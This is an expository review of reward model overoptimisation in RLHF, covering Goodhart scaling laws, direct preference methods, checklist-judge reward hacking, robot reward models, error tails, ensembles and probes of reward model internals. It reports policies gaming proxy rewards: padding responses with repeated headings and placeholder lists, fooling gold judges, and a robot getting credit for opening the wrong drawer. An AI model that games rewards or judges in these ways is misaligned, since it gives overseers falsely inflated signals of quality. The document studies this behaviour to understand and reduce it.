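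Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted its constants to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so the laws predict the policy's true quality but not the score the reward model gives it.

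### What changes the peak

**Reward model size.** Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked after more optimisation and at a higher value. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size. For example, if α/β rises from 2 to 3 because β falls by a third, the peak moves 2.7 times as far out and becomes about 80% higher.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through them gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

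**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster.

A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no better than without the penalty. The effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

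Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak in gold reward and to pass it, so KL divergences are not comparable between the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Developers can also interrupt the optimisation to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the reinforcement learning law gives

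R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The benefit of repeating RLHF grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

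In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the proxies came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that the gold score could not reveal. The experiment also did not measure any difference between the gold model's judgements and what people want. For both reasons, the measured decline in quality could understate the real one.

### Optimisation without a separate reward model

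Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train a policy directly on the comparisons, which makes the policy its own implicit reward model. One might expect these methods to avoid overoptimization because they never search for responses that a reward model scores highly.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the models' win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the summaries were best after a quarter of the training data and got worse with further training.

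Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data support a hump-shaped curve in d but are not enough to choose between the two formulas. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar hump for another direct method. It measured optimisation by the average gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses, and a formula of the same form again fitted the win rates.

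Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately the implicit reward model ranked pairs and how good its summaries were, so ranking accuracy was of little use for predicting the decline in quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only feature the models exploited.

In a toy experiment, a small network was trained on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With all three training methods, the network gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. As in the earlier example with three possible responses, the loss did not control where the probability went. True quality can therefore fall even without a search against a separate reward model.

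### Larger gold models and newer reward models

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with newer models. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so the gold model and proxies are less likely to share errors than in the original experiment. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

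Their theory treats the responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies, on average, about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean when N is large. If there are M comparisons, they involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are suitable answers to any given prompt. No policy can then do better, on average, than

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

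where K is the limit on the KL divergence. Until K reaches the second term, more optimisation can help. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data ceiling by only 37%.

In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth as the square root of M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for this exact law. Because the number of comparisons per prompt was fixed at 300, larger datasets also covered more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the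 improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so its ideal reward model does not extrapolate at all. The real proxies did generalise, since selection improved the responses even though every test prompt was new. The theory and experiment agree on the shape of the curve, but that is not evidence that reward models only memorise.

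*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against generative judges with an online version of DPO, in which the judge compares new responses from the policy during training. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered directly, increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the larger judge would win about 79% of comparisons with the one trained with the smaller judge.

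Judges that reasoned in writing first did not improve as steadily with size. The 8-billion-parameter judge led to a peak of 1507, but the 14-billion-parameter judge led to a peak of only 1451. A larger reward model usually postpones or reduces overoptimization, but this result shows that the smooth trend from 2022 does not extend to every kind of judge.

### Written checklists as rewards

Many developers now use rubrics, which are written checklists for each prompt. A language model judges which items a response satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of those items. This judge usually learns what the items mean from general training rather than from comparisons of responses, so experiments with rubrics bear on learned reward models only indirectly, although the policy is still optimising a neural network's imperfect scores.

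In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scored the policy every 20 steps on questions from a different benchmark than the training prompts. In the run mentioned earlier, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and medical rubrics, the gold score peaked near step 240 while the proxy score went on climbing to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. Policies of three sizes showed the same pattern in medicine and in science:

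| Policy size | Medicine: peak gold | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The medical decline was modest, but the science decline was severe. On the training prompts' own rubrics, meanwhile, the rewards reached 93% to 98%.

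The outputs changed in a recognisable way. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response from the 8-billion-parameter model ran to the length limit. The training judge's errors also ran almost entirely in one direction. It often accepted items that the gold judge rejected, but it rejected an item that the gold judge accepted in at most 3.1% of cases. This looks more like a proxy feature than scattered local errors, because the policy found a general format that earned credit across many prompts. (Randomly leaving out checklist items during training reduced the decline.)

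*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak training judge, again GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge is an open-weight model that agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of checklist items. The researchers measured how much of the credit a policy had just begun to receive on checklist items was rejected by the whole panel. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

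They also sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited items by type. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that satisfied only part of a requirement. In 35% it credited something the response left unstated, and in 29% it accepted something too general or merely related. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and strong judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Such stable errors are easier to explain by a few consistent tendencies than by many unrelated mistakes.

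### Runs in which gold reward keeps rising

True quality does not always decline during a training run. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same with their strong judge. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written checklists, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

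Whether that result is a success for better reward models depends on which measure is treated as gold. The three leading models preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared responses using the medical checklists, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts when they judged overall quality without the checklists. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

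The strong judge had mostly applied the checklist correctly, but the checklist was a poor proxy for quality because it mostly rewarded responses for including things. A gold score that uses the same checklist cannot reveal this flaw, however accurate the judge is.

A gold judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, describes experiments in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. With reasoning judges, the policy learned outputs that also fooled the gold judge, and it reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of rising quality only if it comes from a source unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as a proof checker or a record of what physically happened.

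### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A simulator can record whether a robot actually completed its task, because it tracks which object moved. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images and an instruction to estimate whether the robot has succeeded. The researchers divided attempts into successes, wrong-object failures (in which the robot opened another drawer instead of the middle one) and other failures.

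| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement with either reward model. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

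Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because little happened in them. It scored a success above a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named, a clear case of a proxy feature.

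The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with its factor of e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, explains why both successes and wrong-object failures became more common. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall. In a rough calculation with β = 0.5, where every attempt gets the average score for its type, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, mostly replacing attempts in which little happened. The measured final rates were 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-object failures.

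Stronger optimisation can still produce the usual decline in true quality. In one version of the experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which determined how it moved. Some training runs concentrated on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-object failures then became dominant and success fell. The same reward model can therefore produce either rising success with a hidden error or falling success, depending on how strongly the policy is optimised against it.

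Luo and colleagues used the formula to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. They predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when the decoy was in the favoured position. With the decoy there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training with the same reward model eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%.

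## Does the fall in true reward show that extrapolation failed?

Optimising a policy against a reward model often raises true reward at first and then lowers it, while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attributed most of this fall to reward models failing outside their training distribution. They reasoned by elimination that the fall must have a cause other than random noise, because true reward would keep rising if noise were the reward model's only fault.

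Their calculation takes the proxy reward to be the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, with variance V for the true reward and N for the noise, then among responses with a given proxy reward

average true gain = proxy gain × V / (V + N),

where each gain is the distance above the starting policy's average. With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 units brings a true gain of 1. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the same proxy gain brings only half a unit. Noise wastes part of the selection, but selecting harder always helps. The formula is also nearly right for noise of other shapes, as long as it stays within a narrow range.

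Gao and colleagues named the possible causes of the decline using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the forms of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

| Kind of Goodhart effect | What goes wrong | Gao and colleagues' view of its role |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours noise as well as quality | Smaller gains, but no fall |
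| Extremal | A relationship in the training data breaks down at extreme values | Main cause of the fall |
| Causal | The proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it | Much like regressional |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy | None, because their models were too weak |

Their example of an extremal effect is the proxy "longer is better" extended too far. In their law for best-of-n, d(α − βd), they attribute the β term mostly to extremal effects, so they interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness outside the training distribution. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly, and they acknowledge that noise that breaks the assumptions of their calculation remains a possible explanation.

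### What a fall establishes

For the best policy under a KL penalty, let λ be the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the penalty's weight. As λ increases, responses that score above the policy's current average gain probability and the rest lose it. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

d(true reward)/dλ = Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

with the covariance taken over the responses the policy currently writes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a condition of this kind to find the best stopping point for a softened version of best-of-n.

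True reward falls when, among the policy's current responses, those the reward model scores higher tend to be worse. The size of the reward model's error doesn't matter in itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if the reward model's score equals the true reward plus a constant, however large, it still ranks every response correctly and optimisation does no harm.

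A reward signal can also fail without any fall in true reward. Wahi describes a case in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Rare errors on familiar responses

Best-of-n may not leave the training distribution at all. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the training comparisons were pairs of responses from the same policy that best-of-n later sampled, with 180,000 responses in total. A type of response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts would appear about 180 times in that set. Best-of-n may select rare responses, but many of them resemble something in the data.

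Rare errors can make true reward fall even if they have nothing to do with quality. Suppose true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in the earlier example, the reward model overrates one response in a thousand, here by 5 points and at random, and is otherwise exactly right. The average true reward of the selected response is then roughly:

| Number of samples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
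|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With 100 samples, there is usually no overrated response. With 3,000 there are about three, and one of them nearly always gets the highest score, although its quality is only average. With 100,000 there are about a hundred, and selection among them favours the good ones again. The errors are independent of quality and never exceed 5 points, yet more than half of the gain disappears between 100 and 3,000 samples. Scattered local errors, which a piecewise fit would produce, are enough to cause this drop, even though no rule has been extended too far.

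Khalaf and colleagues describe four shapes that the curve of true reward can take: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, steady decline, and a fall and then a rise. They say the shape depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at the bottom and top of the proxy's ranking. They also say the curve can turn at most once, but the curve in the table turns twice. (They assume bounded rewards, but capping the rewards in this example at a high value would barely change the curve.) Their proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with the number of samples. The curve does turn at most once if average true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it.

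They also produced a fall in true reward on purpose. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a reward model's scores as the proxy. They set the true reward to match these scores except in a top slice, where it fell as the proxy rose. As n increased, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. Every response came from the starting policy, so errors at the top of the ordinary range of scores were enough to cause the fall.

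### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, other policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. They do this by producing extreme scores slightly more often.

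For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. To raise the average by about 10 points, a policy could produce scores above 10,000 once in a thousand responses instead of once in a trillion. Its KL divergence from the original policy would be about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 responses would reduce the divergence to 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), the first change would require about 10 nats, and moving to higher scores would not reduce that. So when scores have a heavy tail, a KL penalty may do little to limit the proxy reward, and true quality can stay where it started because so few responses change.

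Selection has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues considered selecting responses that score above a threshold, when errors in the score are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value, because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. True reward can therefore rise and then lose all its gains without any change in what the proxy tracks. If the independent errors have sufficiently light tails instead, true reward eventually grows without limit, although it can fall along the way, as in the example of rare errors.

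Errors that are independent of quality can't make the selected response worse, on average, than a random one, because for any given error a better response scores higher and is more likely to be selected. If quality falls below its starting level, the errors must depend on quality, or training must have done damage unrelated to the score. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, leading models preferred the starting policy to the trained one on most prompts when they judged overall quality, which independent errors can't explain.

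Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked approximately normal, as did a smaller Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring texts found none that would be useful to a policy. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were probably light-tailed, and that the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed probably came from errors that depend on quality. However, they did not test the reward models Gao and colleagues used, and a stronger search might have found heavier tails.

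### Errors that depend on quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens when the error depends on the true reward. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with covariance C, the true gain per unit of proxy gain at high scores is

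(V + C) / (V + N + 2C).

With C = 0, this is the formula from the start of this section. With V = 1, N = 4 and C = −1.5, it gives −0.25, so each one-point gain in proxy reward lowers true reward by a quarter of a point. The result can't be negative if V is larger than N. Because the relationship is a straight line, it can produce a steady decline but not a rise followed by a fall. That would require, for example, rare large errors or a relationship that changes at high scores.

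In the other example, true reward has a minimum of zero, and large errors mostly affect low-quality responses. Optimisation then drives true reward to that minimum. True reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Measuring the tails of a reward model's scores is therefore not enough to tell how safe the model is to optimise against.

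When a reward model overextends a proxy feature, its errors depend on quality. If it favours length without limit, for example, it overrates the most padded answers most. But errors can depend on quality for other reasons. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a reward model judges very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. These errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling responses, so strong selection can't raise true quality above the middling range. The explanation that Gao and colleagues preferred remains plausible, but it needs evidence other than the curve.

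### A scaling law with no concept to extend

The scaling law that Aouad and colleagues proposed fits their data well, even though a reward model has no concept to learn in their theory. In the theory, responses are unrelated draws, so the quality of one answer can't be used to predict the quality of a similar one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

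The proof limits the gain in two ways. For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory shows that for any t > 0

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). The dataset sets a second limit. It gives no information about the reward of any response outside it, so on average the policy can't do better than the best suitable response in the dataset. The dataset contains at most 2pM suitable responses on average, where p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The same calculation with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). To show that the limits are nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives their complete order. The policy then picks the best one that suits the prompt.

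True reward never falls in this model if the proxy is ideal. The ideal proxy gives each response the average true reward that the data imply, so a response that nobody compared gets the average score. Extra optimisation then neither raises nor lowers true reward. The law concerns the height of the peak and doesn't explain the decline after it.

For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained only 0.2 percentage points more of the variation in peak gold reward than ln M did. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root departs from a straight line in ln M by only about 4% of its total rise, and each fit used just ten reward models. The evidence is somewhat better for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. When Aouad and colleagues reweighted responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty, the square root explained 97.0% of the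 variation, compared with 96.3% for ln M, a statistically significant difference.

The good fit is weak evidence against learned concepts. The real proxies generalised to new prompts. Each curve also had a free intercept and slope, so the test checked the shape of the growth but not its predicted size. A reward model that gradually learned a real concept could also show steeply diminishing returns. Finally, the gold scores weren't normally distributed within prompts, so the law seems to hold for reasons its proof doesn't cover.

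### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds give more direct evidence. If the training comparisons determine a rule, right or wrong, every run should learn it and make the same errors. Where the comparisons don't determine the scores, different runs may score the same response differently.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from different seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Disagreement increased as a policy trained against one of them,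 especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was smaller between reward models from the same pretraining run.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether a group of reward models could prevent the decline. They trained five models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of these to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

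True reward did not fall under best-of-n with either of the two cautious methods, even with 12,500 samples. Plain averaging also prevented the fall when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality.

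Using the lowest of five reward models' scores helps only if at least one of the models doesn't overrate the response. Much of the decline in these experiments must therefore have come from errors that the five models did not share. This is evidence for a piecewise fit, at least for small reward models trained on noisy labels.

Disagreement between reward models is weaker evidence when it is measured on raw scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave the same responses substantially different scores, with an average variance above 4, and treats this as a sign of uncertainty. But some of the variance may come from the harmless constants that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free in each model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a term to the loss that keeps the scores of each pair centred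 near zero.

Even real disagreement about which response is better doesn't always mean that the models fit their data locally. If correctness and confidence go together in the data, one training run may put more weight on correctness and another on confidence. Each model would then follow a consistent rule, but they would disagree about hesitant correct answers.

### Errors that reward models share

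Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each reward model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. With J reward models,

variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance / J.

Averaging reduces only the second term, and disagreement between the models measures only the errors specific to each one, so the models can agree closely and still be wrong. If their errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging J models reduces error variance only as much as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would.

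Changing the seed doesn't reduce this correlation much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. At a correlation of 0.38, five judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that above 2.6.

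Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even among reward models from different pretraining runs. Combining five of them improved results. For summaries, best-of-n with the largest models beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But policies trained against the combined score still drifted in recognisable directions:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
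- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Policies trained against the individual reward models drifted in the same directions. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner". This shared drift is much better evidence of a proxy feature than the fall in true reward is, because independent patches would be unlikely to produce the same drift in every run.

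The source of a shared error is harder to establish. The preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the labels could have taught every reward model to favour length. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The models' preference for lists may have come from a subtler pattern in the labels or from values inherited from pretraining, since all five pretraining runs used the same text. Fein and colleagues suggest that a shared error could also come from the writing style of particular language models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the responses in popular preference datasets, and reward models trained on these may learn to favour their style.

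Using more capable models may not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. These models were answering questions, not scoring responses, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

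Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If true quality were h points higher for some response and every reward model's error were h points lower, the scores would not change. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure is indistinguishable from an error that all the reward models share. They recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, so that random errors cancel out of the estimate.

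## What do measurements inside reward models show?

Besides comparing a reward model's scores with outside measures of quality, researchers can examine the activations that produce them. A reward model that has learned to detect correctness should have different activations from one that has learned to detect only length, even on responses they score the same.

### The geometry of a score

Since the reward head computes r = w · h + b from the final internal state h, the constant b cancels when two responses A and B are compared:

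r(A) − r(B) = w · (h_A − h_B).

Only the part of the difference that lies along w affects the comparison. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 coordinates, so it can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. If one of these directions encodes the response's language, a probe can identify the language perfectly even though the score doesn't depend on it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers typically use "feature" to mean any meaningful information they can extract from activations. Such a feature may have no effect on the output. To find out whether it does, researchers have to answer the counterfactual question of what the score would have been if only this part of the activation had been different.

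The state h is itself a sum. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Multiplying every term by w splits the score into shares:

r = b + w · (input embedding) + the sum over all blocks of w · (block's output).

In models that normalise h before the head, the shares are exact only if that rescaling counts as part of w.

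### What probes can recover

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRMBench in *Probing Preference Representations*. The benchmark tests what a linear probe can recover from h. They froze each reward model and trained probes to predict six properties of a response, with about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples for each property. The labels for harmlessness came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per property, and the hard version has three, such as harmful, slightly harmful and harmless.

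GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B has the highest average of the reward models in the main comparison. The table compares it with a baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is listed as its underlying language model.

| Property | Reward model, easy | Baseline, easy | Reward model, hard | Baseline, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 75.6% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% | 71.8% | 64.1% |
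| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% | 59.6% | 56.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 63.0% | 61.9% |

Huo and colleagues discuss the baseline as the plain language model, but elsewhere they describe their baselines as trained on preference data. If it is the plain model, most of what the probes recover was there before any reward training. Probe results improved over the baseline by more than 10 points for harmlessness but only 3 to 5 for correctness. No reward model in the main comparison exceeded 51.5% on the three-label correctness task, although correctness is probably closest to what developers want a score to reflect.

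Some of the high figures may mean very little. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, probably because 90.9% of the test responses had the same label and the probes gave that label to nearly every response.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is for training a policy. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and optimised the same policy against each one with PPO. For every property, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that property. But the reward models differed mainly in their amount of training data and starting language model. Any measure that improves with more data or a larger network would also correlate with the win rate here, so the result does not show that the information the probes found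 improved the policy.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to extrapolation, the researchers grouped the internal states of MRMBench responses into clusters, then skipped PPO updates for any response whose state was far from every cluster centre. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single training run per method, but they fit the idea that scores become less reliable for responses far from familiar ones. The distance to a cluster can't show which concepts a score relies on, because its formula doesn't include w. Huo and colleagues nevertheless interpret closeness to the harmlessness clusters, for example, as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness.

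### Sparse features: concepts or surface cues?

Unlike a probe, which finds only the properties a researcher chooses to look for, a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. It is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. Training minimises the rebuilding error while limiting how many features can be active at once. Researchers or a language model then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

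Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built these features into a reward model called SARM. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attached a frozen encoder and trained the remaining layers and a reward head on comparisons. The score is then a weighted sum of features. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o named them from examples:

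| GPT-4o's label | Weight in the score (× 10⁻⁴) | One text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A calculation with its final answer in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke set in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice on deleting evidence of hacking |

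The labels sound like concepts, but the examples give less reason to think the model learned those concepts. An offer of further help is a stock closing line with no ethical content. A boxed answer makes a response look like a mathematical solution whether or not the solution is right, so a reward model that adds points for this feature could have learned a proxy for correctness.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for other responses hardly changed. In a weighted sum, changing one weight can affect only responses in which that feature is active, so the result mainly shows where the feature is active. It also provides some evidence of transfer, because they chose the feature on one benchmark and tested it on another.

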